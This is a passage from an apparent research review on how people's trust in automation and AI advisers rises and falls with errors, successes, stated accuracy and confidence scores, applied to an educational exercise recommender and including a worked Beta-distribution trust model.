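In Lee and Moray's model, a fault can lower trust even if output holds up. In *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray (1996) also found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered operators' trust, even when the plant's overall performance did not suffer. Operators' trust followed how competent they thought the automation was, and they monitored it less when they trusted it more.

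Muir and Moray varied how accurately the pump followed commands and how accurately its display showed the true rate. Each could be accurate, off by a constant error or off by a random one. Trust was highest when the pump or display was accurate, lower with a constant error and lowest with a random one. An operator can learn to allow for a pump that always runs 10% too fast, but not for one whose error changes each time.

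Jieun Lee's two replications used the same nine combinations of pump and display. Random errors in the display lowered average trust from about 83 to 75 out of 100 in one replication and from about 84 to 75 in the other, but had no statistically significant effect on output. Constant errors in the pump's response reduced output, but their effect on overall trust was not statistically significant in either replication. With so few operators, the replications could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. Still, the operators seem to have judged the pump more by what the display showed than by what the pump did to the milk. Nine of the twelve operators in the first replication noticed that something was wrong, but they could not tell a faulty display from a faulty pump.

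If pupils react similarly, a recommender could lose trust through flaws that don't harm learning. A wrong chapter number in an exercise's title may make a pupil doubt the program even if the exercise teaches exactly what she needs. A program that consistently chooses exercises slightly too easy for her may harm her progress more but reduce her trust less, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

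The link between trust and use was also weaker in the replications. Muir and Moray reported a high positive correlation between the two. In Jieun Lee's first replication, the correlation between trust and time spent with the automatic pump was 0.31, and in the second 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

### Does faith come first?

Muir theorized that faith develops last, but Muir and Moray's data suggested that it mattered first. Operators rated the pump's predictability (how well they could predict its behavior from moment to moment), its dependability (how much they could count on it to do its job) and their faith in it (how well it would cope with other states of the plant in future). The researchers then checked which of these ratings best predicted overall trust at different points in the experiment.

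The replications, which also led to journal articles in 2021 and 2022, produced different results. The table compares the replications with the original study, using Jieun Lee's figures.

| | Muir and Moray (1996) | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students, 7 of them in engineering | 12 engineering students, 6 of them women |
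| Operators analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Training | At least 7 sessions, and an output score of 80% | 8 to 17 sessions, and a score of 80% | Until a score of 80% or the seventh session |
| Time with automatic pump | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Best predictor of trust, in order | Faith, dependability, predictability | Dependability throughout | Dependability, then faith at the end of training, then dependability |

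After the operators' first use of the automatic pump, dependability accounted for 90% of the variation in trust in the first replication and 86% in the second. Faith accounted for 45% and 16%. Jieun Lee suggests that people in 2018 were more used to automation than people in the 1980s, which could also explain why they used the automatic pump more. But the operators in the replications were also Japanese rather than Canadian and received no bonus, and Jieun Lee had to guess some of the plant's settings because the original article did not give them all.

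A simpler explanation is the wording of the questions. "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?" is close to asking "To what extent do you trust the pump?", so operators should answer both similarly whatever their trust is based on. At two points in the first replication, their answers about dependability and predictability also overlapped too much for the analysis to separate them cleanly. Each analysis had only six to ten operators, so one or two unusual people could change which question best predicted trust. The replications therefore give good reason to doubt that faith comes first, but weaker reason to believe that dependability does.

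Muir and Moray's conclusion about competence has a similar problem. They found that ratings of the pump's competence predicted trust better than ratings of its responsibility, meaning how well it performed the task it was designed for. In the replications, responsibility was usually the better predictor. The questions for both are about whether the pump does its job, so the disagreement doesn't undermine the broader finding that operators trusted a pump they thought was working well.

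### One wrong diagnosis

The automation in the milk plant takes over part of the work, whereas a recommender gives advice that a person can check and reject. A recommender is therefore more like the aid that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch tested in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). Their participants, all engineering students, looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. Whenever something broke, the aid named the cause and proposed a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by opening the relevant gauges on the screen. The researchers had told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect.

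Consistently good advice left many students unprepared for bad advice. In a first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid. It gave correct diagnoses for three 40-minute blocks and then a wrong one, which 18 of the students accepted. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The second experiment, with 88 students, examined how trust and checking change after a failure. One group of 22 received 20 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a wrong one. Their trust rose at first, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis, to slightly below its starting level. Another 22 students had the same sequence, but the aid also gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. Their trust dropped at once and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. Manzey and colleagues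 estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the early failure.

When the aid failed again at the end, this group's trust fell less than it had the first time. The students may have learned to expect occasional errors, but their trust was also lower beforehand than that of students who had seen no errors, so it had less room to fall. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

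Trust ratings recovered, but students who had seen the early failure kept checking the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the other group throughout the session. They opened 97.4% of the gauges they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not seen it. At the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

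However, looking at the evidence was not always enough. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every gauge they needed, but four of those five could not correctly recall what the gauges had shown. Similarly, a pupil could open the program's explanation for choosing an exercise and click "start" without noticing that it makes no sense.

### From a plant to a recommender

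These experiments show that trust can recover through good performance alone. Ratings rose once the pump and the aid worked again, although participants received no apology or explanation for the errors. Because the experimenters scheduled the failures, they could be more confident that the failures caused the falls in trust than a researcher who observes pupils and waits for a recommender to go wrong.

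There is some evidence that this extends beyond control rooms. In a driving simulator, Jieun Lee asked drivers of a partly automated car to take over when the automation failed on the third of four drives. Trust dipped, but not statistically significantly, and after a faultless fourth drive it was higher than before the failure. The number of drivers who said they trusted the car also rose after the faultless drive, except among those who had received little information beforehand and then experienced a malfunction rather than a limitation of the system. Drivers may forgive a failure more easily if they knew it was possible. A recommender could give pupils similar notice at the start of a new topic by telling them that it has little information about them.

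Conditions in the simulated plants were unusually good for regaining trust. Jieun Lee's operators had hours of training and saw their output score as they worked, so they could quickly tell how well things were going. The students using the spacecraft aid saw a diagnosis for every fault, whether or not they accepted it, and could compare it with the gauges. A pupil has had no such training, gets her feedback much later, and can stop using the program, whereas people in these experiments had agreed to stay for the whole session.

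The errors were also simpler than a recommender's. A diagnosis of a broken valve is right or wrong, but a recommended exercise can be slightly too hard, or suit a pupil who slept well but not one who didn't. Most participants were engineering students, and failures had no real consequences because the milk plant and spacecraft were simulated.

The 20 correct diagnoses give only a rough idea of how long a recommender might need to regain trust. At one exercise each school day, 20 good exercises would take four weeks. But the students in the experiment saw all 20 diagnoses within two hours, so it is unknown whether trust depends only on the number of successes or also on the time between them. Over four weeks, the pupil might forget the bad exercise, or she might forget the good ones and remember only the bad one.

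## Trial-by-trial experiments: how successes and errors add up

Manzey and colleagues asked their students about trust only five times in a session. This showed that trust recovered, but not how much each correct diagnosis added to it. Other researchers use tasks so short that people can do dozens in an hour. In each trial, a person gets advice from a machine, makes a decision, usually learns the right answer and then rates their trust in the machine. Researchers can use these ratings to work out how much an error lowers trust, how many successes make up for it, and whether the error's timing matters.

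### Four quality monitors

In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017) had 21 people, most of them university students, inspect drinking glasses in a simulated factory. Before choosing whether to pass or examine each glass, the inspectors saw only a warning light, which came on when an automatic quality monitor classed the glass as faulty. The screen then showed the glass's true condition and added or subtracted a fictitious $100, and the inspectors rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Everyone used four monitors, each for 30 trials. One monitor was always right. The others were right on 90%, 80% and 70% of trials on average and made their errors at random points.

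Trust in the three imperfect monitors began at about 0.6, on a scale from each person's lowest rating (0) to their highest (1). It settled after 20 to 25 trials for the 90% and 80% monitors and after 26 for the 70% monitor. By the last five trials, average trust followed accuracy almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.9996, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only four averages, one per monitor. Everyone also used the perfect monitor first, and the comparison may have lowered their trust in the other three. Still, the inspectors' ratings matched the order of the monitors' accuracy within a 45-minute session.

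Errors moved trust further than successes did, which researchers call negativity bias. One error lowered trust by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Successes added less, and their effect soon levelled off: four in a row raised trust by 0.203 and five by 0.205. Yu and colleagues conclude that each further error in a row lowers trust more than the last. Their averages support this only for the third error, since the second lowered trust by a further 0.15 and the third by 0.26. Even a monitor that errs 30% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting three given trials all wrong, so the average for three errors probably comes from few cases.

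Trust in the 70% monitor declined over the 30 trials, but trust in the 80% monitor did not. As their trust fell, people went against the 70% monitor's advice more often, though they had no other information to use. They could expect to do worse as a result, as could a pupil who rejects a recommender's advice at random.

### When people have an answer of their own

A pupil usually has some idea of what she needs to practise, and can compare a recommendation with it. Yang and colleagues built this kind of comparison into a memory test. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then wrote about famous people for four minutes, a task meant to make the pictures harder to remember. In each of the 40 trials that followed, they picked which of two pictures they had seen before. A decision aid then recommended the left or right picture, and they could change their answer.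 After learning whether their final answer was correct, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
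| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. Lee and Moray, and later Manzey and colleagues, found a similar asymmetry with only one or two failures per person, where each failure might have stood out because it was rare. In this study, the least reliable aid failed 12 times in 40 trials, and the asymmetry remained.

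The table also shows that trust varied with people's own final answers, as well as with whether the aid was right. When people first had the right answer and the aid was wrong, they lost 5.0 points of trust if they switched to its answer and 3.7 if they kept their own, although the advice was equally bad. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. They found no such effect for good advice, where the difference between 1.9 and 1.6 was not statistically significant. However, the experimenters did not decide who switched. People who kept their answer may have remembered the picture better or expected little from the aid, and either could also explain their smaller loss of trust.

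A second pattern, the contrast effect, depends on how the person would have done alone. Good advice raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong (1.9 against 1.2). Bad advice lowered trust more when the first answer had been right (5.0 against 4.2), though this difference fell just short of significance. The contrast effect can be sensible, although Yang and colleagues count both patterns as departures from rational judgement. If the person and the aid both recognise a picture, the picture may have been easy, so the aid's success is weak evidence of its skill. An error on an easy picture is stronger evidence about the aid's skill.

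This suggests that a pupil loses the most trust in a recommender when it makes errors she can easily recognise. If she mastered adding fractions last year, an exercise on them should reduce her trust more than a subtle misjudgement that her teacher would also have made. A recommender that mostly suggests what she would have chosen anyway should gain her trust slowly, however accurate it is.

After the fortieth trial, trust averaged 56.6 for the 70% reliable aid, 73.8 for the 80% aid and 81.6 for the 90% aid. The aid's reliability did not significantly affect the size of individual increases or decreases in trust, but people with a less reliable aid had more decreases.

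### A model that keeps count

If trust is the sum of many small steps, a formula should be able to predict it from a machine's record. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, propose one with two running totals. (This is not the Guo whose framework for measuring reliance appeared earlier.) The first total, α, stands for good experience and the second, β, for bad:

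trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, w_f, to β. Each person has their own starting totals and weights. Strictly, the model describes trust after each trial as a Beta distribution, a spread of values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on α and β, and the formula gives the average of that spread.

Suppose the pupil starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and each success adds 1 to α while each failure adds 2 to β (these numbers are invented).

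| What happens | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Five good exercises | 11 | 4 | 0.73 |
| One bad exercise | 11 | 6 | 0.65 |
| Six good exercises | 17 | 6 | 0.74 |

One bad exercise wipes out most of what five good ones had gained, and it takes six more to restore her trust. With a little algebra, the size of each step is:

fall after a failure = trust × w_f / (α + β + w_f)

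rise after a success = (1 − trust) × w_s / (α + β + w_s)

Negativity bias therefore has two sources in the model. Failures have a larger weight than successes, and a person who already trusts a machine has more trust to lose than to gain. Even with equal weights, a failure would lower her trust more than a success would raise it whenever her trust was above one half. Rempel made the same point about couples.

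The number of successes needed to undo one failure is (w_f / w_s) × trust / (1 − trust). With the weights above, this is 5.5 at a trust of 0.73, which is why six exercises were enough and five would not have been. At a trust of 0.90, it is 18. A highly trusted recommender therefore needs many good recommendations to regain the trust it loses after one bad one, even though users may still trust it more than a mediocre recommender.

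Both totals only grow, so each step gets smaller as experience accumulates, and trust settles. For a machine with reliability r, it settles at:

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

At 80% reliability this gives 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. The recommender makes four good choices for every bad one, and at a trust level of 0.67, four successes exactly undo one failure. After 100 exercises, α is 86 and β is 44, and another bad exercise lowers her trust by only 0.01. A failure can lower trust much more when people have little earlier experience. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), the trust of 30 people fell by about 20 points out of 100 at each of two failures in construction tasks with a robot.

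The formula also accounts for the finding that trust held up for an 80% reliable monitor but not for a 70% reliable one. With these weights, someone who starts at 0.60 needs three successes per failure to stay there, which means 75% reliability. The threshold rises with initial trust. Someone who starts at 0.80 needs eight successes per failure, or 89% reliability, so an 80% reliable recommender would lower their trust. If a school promotes a program too strongly, a record of good and bad exercises that would otherwise have raised pupils' trust may lower it.

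Settled trust also adjusts slowly when the machine changes. Suppose that after those 100 exercises an update raises the recommender's reliability from 80% to 95%. The pupil's trust should eventually reach 0.90, but after 100 more exercises it is only 0.77. Lee and Moray's equation does not have this slowdown, because its steps do not shrink with experience.

### How well the model predicts people

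Guo and Yang tested the formula on data from an earlier experiment in which 39 people steered four drones while looking for threats in the drones' pictures. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang gave the model the ratings from the first ten trials and then one rating in every ten, and used it to predict the rest. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo.

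The comparison somewhat favours the new model, since Guo and Yang had to remove variables that the other two normally use, such as how often people intervene. They also did not report the error from assuming that trust stays at the last reported rating, an assumption that might be hard to beat for people whose trust has settled. The new model's error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials, so its predictions depend a good deal on frequent correction.

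The formula did not fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust moved with the machine's record and then settled. "Oscillators" had trust that swung up and down throughout, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust however the machine performed.

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same three types among 130 people who did a similar task with a worse threat detector, which was right only 62% to 70% of the time. There were 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. The disbelievers checked the detector's result themselves on 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian group. They were not significantly better at finding threats, and they did worse at the steering task, which they had to leave each time they checked.

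The weights that Chung and Yang fitted complicate the usual account of negativity bias. In the Bayesian group, a success counted for slightly more than a failure, 2.21 against 1.88 on average, whereas in Guo and Yang's data failures counted for more in most people. In the formula, a failure still lowers the Bayesian group's trust more than a success raises it, but only because their trust began at about 0.64 and so had more room to fall than to rise. Their starting totals were also large, about 232 for α and 128 for β, while 100 trials at these reliabilities add only about 210 to the two combined. Even at the end of the experiment, their initial trust therefore counted for more than the detector's performance. These figures are averages over people, and a few very large values could inflate them. For disbelievers, a failure counted 15 times as much as a success, so their trust in a detector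 that is right two thirds of the time would settle near 0.1.

Knowing a user's type in advance would help designers. Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics and found that the groups differed on seven. Disbelievers, for example, were more neurotic and expected less of automation. A decision tree using these seven characteristics correctly classified 70% of the people in the test set. Guessing "Bayesian decision maker" every time would do about as well, because 70% of all participants were of that type, but the tree did identify some members of the smaller groups. With 28 comparisons, we would expect one or two differences by chance.

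### Does it matter when the errors come?

The Beta model adds up successes and failures, so two people who have seen the same number of each end with the same trust, whatever order they saw them in. Studies of first impressions test this prediction.

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals. Each photograph had a label from a simulated image classifier and a highlight over the parts of the picture that supported the label. The classifier was right on 19 and wrong on 21. Half the participants saw all the right labels first and half saw all the wrong ones first. Of the 111 people in the analysis, 55 had studied entomology at university for at least a year and the rest knew little about it. Nobody told the participants which labels were right. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five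 photographs.

The order of correct and incorrect labels affected trust only among participants who knew about insects. When the correct labels came first, their trust started high and fell a long way. When the incorrect labels came first, it started low and rose only slightly as the classifier improved. One participant noticed the improvement but no longer cared, because the earlier misidentifications "were too scandalous". Of the 27 knowledgeable participants who saw the errors first, 11 said they had never trusted the classifier, and only 8 said their trust had grown.

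The Beta model can reproduce much of this without giving first impressions any special weight. With the pupil's numbers, a person who sees the right labels first has a trust of 0.73 after five photographs and 0.35 after all 40. A person who sees the wrong labels first goes from 0.30 to the same 0.35. The experiment also found a steep fall and a slight rise. People's estimates of accuracy are harder to reconcile with the model. Afterwards, knowledgeable people who had seen the right labels first thought the classifier more accurate than those who had seen the wrong ones first, although all had seen the same 40 labels. The effect of order on a trust questionnaire at the end was in the same direction but just missed significance.

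The people who knew little about insects trusted the classifier in either order and overestimated its accuracy, although it was wrong more often than right. They could not recognize most of its errors, and in the model β counts only the failures a person notices. A pupil new to a topic resembles these novices, because she can't easily tell that an exercise is teaching her the wrong thing, while her teacher resembles the entomologists. A recommender also tends to make its errors in the unlucky order, because it chooses worst at the start, when a teacher deciding whether to use it is most likely to be watching.

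First impressions might matter less when people come back on another day. In Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, 201 people looked for housing on a simulated website in three sessions, two days apart. In each session they did two searches, each for the one house out of twelve that met a set of requirements, and they could ask a recommender for a suggestion. Within a session, the recommender was either right both times or wrong both times, and the eight groups covered every possible sequence of good and bad sessions. Participants filled in the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues after each session.

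A single good session raised average trust more if it came first than if it came last. Tolmeijer and colleagues averaged trust over all three sessions, and an early success can raise all three ratings while a late one raises only the last, so the difference doesn't necessarily support their conclusion that first impressions matter. With the pupil's numbers again, the Beta model gives an average of 0.52 for a group with one good session at the start and 0.39 for a group with one at the end, although both finish at 0.40. Among the groups with two good sessions, order made no significant difference. The model predicts a difference there too, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

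In the group whose first session was bad and whose next two were good, trust rose from each session to the next. People's use of the suggestions changed faster than their trust. In the group with two bad sessions followed by a good one, hardly anyone who looked at a suggestion in the second session accepted it, but about 70% did in the third. They could check the house against the requirements before submitting it, so they didn't have to trust the recommender to benefit from it.

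That only worked for people who asked. In the group that never got a good suggestion, the share asking for one fell from 54% on the first task to 29% on the last. Across all groups, 26 people never asked, so they had no evidence about the recommender. Few pupils can check an exercise as thoroughly as people can check a house, so a bad start may be harder for them to undo.

### Feedback that comes a day late

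All of these models assume that people learn quickly whether the machine was right. Guo and Yang list this as a limitation of their model, along with the assumptions that the machine's ability stays constant and that each result is either a success or a failure. None of these three assumptions holds for an exercise recommender.

*A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the first assumption. Its 53 volunteers took part in five sessions with two days between them. In each session they looked for soldiers in 30 images. For each image they made a first decision, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final decision. They got no feedback until the following day, when everyone received a ranking of their score against other participants' scores. One group also received scores for themselves, the AI and their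 final decisions. Another also saw six of the images again with the right answer and an explanation of the AI's recommendation. A third received only the ranking. Everyone rated their trust before the first image and after every ten.

Fer and colleagues trained several kinds of machine-learning model to predict these ratings. The best was a decision tree, which splits cases into smaller and smaller groups according to their characteristics. It explained 70% of the variation in trust, but 52% without each person's first rating and 61% without the participant's identity. Removing any other single variable, such as the kind of feedback, the running totals from the feedback or how often the AI had disagreed with the person, changed the 70% figure by about two percentage points at most.

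So in this experiment, a person's trust on the first day predicted their trust in later sessions better than any single measure of what had happened in between. This fits the large starting totals in Chung and Yang's data, but it may be partly a product of the analysis. The tree could use each person's identity, so it could learn that a particular participant usually answers around five. The result therefore doesn't show how well the tree would predict a new person's trust. Fer and colleagues also left out the whole first session, when trust should change most according to the Beta model, because the ratings varied too much in it.

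If the result holds up, it matters for education, where feedback is nearly always late. A pupil's trust may then stay near its starting level, whether or not that level was justified, because she gets little information that could change it.

### Pooled estimates of the effect of reliability

Single experiments with a few dozen people can mislead, so researchers have also combined results across studies. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) collected 29 studies of people and robots. They could use 10 to analyze correlations and 11 to analyze experiments. The average correlation between trust and the factors studied was 0.26. In the experiments, changing the conditions moved trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, or about 70% of the usual spread between people.

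These averages cover everything the original researchers varied, so they do not estimate the effect of reliability alone. Among the types of factor, the robot's performance and other attributes contributed most and the surroundings a moderate amount, and there was little evidence that the person's characteristics mattered. This seems to conflict with Fer and colleagues, whose best predictors were about the person, but both findings can be true. People may differ greatly in how much they trust machines without age, personality or any other measured trait explaining much of the difference. Chung and Yang's attempt to predict a person's type suggests this is the case.

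*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended the earlier work on robots to automation in general, with 164 effect sizes from 30 studies. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021) did the same for AI in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They found that reliability significantly predicted trust, but so did anthropomorphism (how much a system looks or acts like a person) and other factors unrelated to how well the AI performs. A designer can therefore raise trust without improving the system, which can quickly produce overtrust.

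A more recent analysis, *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction*, covers studies from 2011 to mid-2020 and recommends improving robots' performance where users are unsure how reliable a robot will be. Its evidence for giving performance priority is weak. It sorted studies by the kind of risk people ran with the robot and fitted two statistical models. The model that treated each kind of risk separately gave a significant result, but the one that related the kinds of risk to each other did not.

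The experiment by Yang and colleagues isolates the effect of reliability better than the pooled averages do. Trust after the last trial differed by 25 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations, between the groups with 70% and 90% reliability. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations on the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, which the same people filled in a few minutes later. Both differences are larger than the average effect in the robot experiments, as one would expect when only the machine's reliability changes and people learn the correct answer after every trial.

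An experimenter can't easily set a recommender's accuracy to 70% or 90%. Nourani and colleagues note that it is often difficult or impossible to define a "false suggestion", because nobody can readily assess how well a suggestion fits a user's needs.

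## Experiments with AI advice: stated accuracy, confidence and unexpected errors

In most of the experiments so far, people had to work out how accurate a machine was by watching it. AI advisers often come with a stated accuracy, such as "right 90% of the time", or a confidence score beside each piece of advice, so people have a definite expectation before the first error. How they use that expectation depends a good deal on whether they are later shown which advice was wrong.

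### Choosing a forecaster after seeing it err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 2,367 people in five studies to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They predicted past students' percentile rank among their classmates from details such as test scores and work experience. Before betting, some made 15 practice forecasts, some saw the model's forecasts, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone outside the control group saw the true result after each forecast. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentile points of the true result.

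People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. This was true even of those who saw both sets of forecasts, although 83% of them across the five studies had seen the model do better. In the first study, confidence ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 showed a lopsided reaction to errors.

| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
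| Neither set of forecasts | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Only their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Only the model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model. Seeing their own errors, which were larger, did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

The researchers had introduced the model as a sophisticated one put together by "thoughtful analysts." It missed by about 23 percentile points on average, and the bonuses it would have earned imply that it came within 5 points on only about 18% of forecasts, so people who had expected more had good reason to lose confidence in it. But they were wrong to think it worse than their own judgment, because people's own forecasts came that close only about 14% of the time.

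Later findings show that the title phrase "algorithm aversion" should not be taken to mean that people reject algorithms in general. Even the control group had more confidence in the model than in themselves. Logg and colleagues, whose work Yin and colleagues summarise, found that people trusted predictions about things like song popularity more when they believed an algorithm, rather than a human expert, had made them. This preference weakened when the alternative was the person's own prediction. People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the kind of choice they are given. In Dietvorst's first study, the bet covered all ten forecasts at once. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A pupil who may swap one recommended exercise for another might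 therefore tolerate more errors than one who must accept the whole list.

### Announced accuracy and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust once they have seen how well it performs. Their 1,994 participants read about real speed-dating encounters and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The instructions gave the model's accuracy on earlier data as 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, depending on the group, or gave no figure. All groups saw the same predictions. Halfway through the 40 cases, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

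Before that screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it, compared with 1.4% after the screen.

After participants learned that the model had been wrong on four cases out of 20, their final answers matched the model's more often in the second half. This happened in all ten groups (each announcement came with and without a bonus for correct answers), even when the instructions had promised 95% accuracy. Yin and colleagues think that participants compared the model's score with their own, which was lower for all but 68 of the 1,994. Dietvorst's participants could make the same comparison but still became less willing to use the model. One possible reason is that they saw each error separately, while Yin's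 participants saw two totals side by side. Another is that Yin's participants could decide case by case instead of having to commit for ten rounds, as Dietvorst's did.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 cases, and its announced accuracy was either 60% or 90%. After a score of 55%, the announced accuracy no longer made a significant difference to how much people followed the model. After a score of 100%, people who had read "60%" still followed it significantly less than people who had read "90%", despite overwhelming evidence that the 60% figure was too low for these cases. A model that is right 60% of the time has only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of getting all 20 right. Announcing too low an accuracy may hold back reliance on a good system for longer than the evidence warrants.

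An overstated accuracy figure can also keep affecting how much people rely on a model after they see it perform worse. In a third experiment, 1,042 people read that a model's accuracy was either 50% or 90%, a wider gap than in the earlier experiments. The figure they read still affected their reliance after they saw the model score 55%. The accuracy they observed also affected reliance, whichever figure they had read.

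Stating a model's accuracy does not always raise people's trust in it, and other cues can raise trust about as much. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive? (2020)* found that neither guidelines nor an accuracy statement significantly raised trust in a model that separates deceptive texts from genuine ones. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models (2018)*, which also studied deception detection, found that saying the model was about 87% accurate produced roughly the same trust as showing a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show what the prediction was based on. Even a random heatmap raised trust.

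### Learning to read a distorted confidence score

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence score can show which piece of advice to reject, if correct advice tends to get higher scores. Current systems, including language models, are often overconfident. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked whether people can learn to correct for this.

Each of the 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second. They then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. They got immediate feedback and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help participants judge the answer. The AI's answer counted as right on half of the 50 trials, and its confidence scores followed one of four patterns.

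| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: high when right, low when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident: shifted upwards | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident: shifted downwards | 62% | 88% |
| Inverted: low when right, high when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People learned to allow for scores that were too high or too low, and ended up doing as well as people with standard scores. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula:

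log-odds of the AI being right, in the person's view = b + w × log-odds of the displayed confidence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong, so 50% becomes zero. The number b is baseline trust, and w is how strongly the person responds to the score. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69, so a typical participant thought the AI more likely right than wrong whenever its displayed confidence exceeded about 30%. By the end, the overconfident group trusted the AI less overall (b had fallen to −1.9) but responded far more strongly to its scores (w had risen to about 2.8). Their cut-off was then about 66%, much closer to the optimal 75%.

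The inverted scores were much harder. In that group, 44% of participants got no more than 60% correct over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Their w ended near zero, meaning they had stopped taking a high score as a good sign but had not learned to take it as a bad one. A recommender could produce inverted scores by accident. If a program labels an exercise a "strong match" because it resembles exercises the pupil has already got right, the strongest matches may teach her the least.

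The conditions favoured learning. The scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of trials correctly, and participants got immediate feedback. They also had no useful answer of their own. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, as it usually is for a recommended exercise.

### Why expectations change the cost of an error

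In Li and Steyvers' model, a person's baseline trust, b, changes after each trial by a learning rate multiplied by the surprise, which is the gap between the outcome and what the person expected. With the average starting values, a person who sees a displayed confidence of 90% expects an 89% chance that the AI is right. Using the learning rates for the overconfident group, b then falls by 0.41 if the AI is wrong, but rises by only 0.03 if it is right, because the person expected it to be. At a displayed confidence of 50%, the person expects a 65% chance that the AI is right, and an error lowers b by 0.30.

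The Beta model, which keeps running totals of good experience (α) and bad (β), leads to the same conclusion but also represents how firmly a person holds the expectation. The table uses invented starting totals to show how one bad exercise changes three pupils' expectations, again assuming that each error adds 2 to β.

| The pupil's expectation | α | β | Trust before the error | Trust after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
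| No announcement | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Announced as 90% accurate, belief held loosely | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Announced as 90% accurate, belief held firmly | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

An error reduces trust more when people's high expectations rest on little evidence than when they rest on a lot. This may help explain why a description of "thoughtful analysts" did so little to protect trust in Dietvorst's model, while an accuracy percentage from a large data set kept some influence in Yin's experiments. It does not explain why people held on to a stated accuracy of 60% after 20 correct predictions out of 20.

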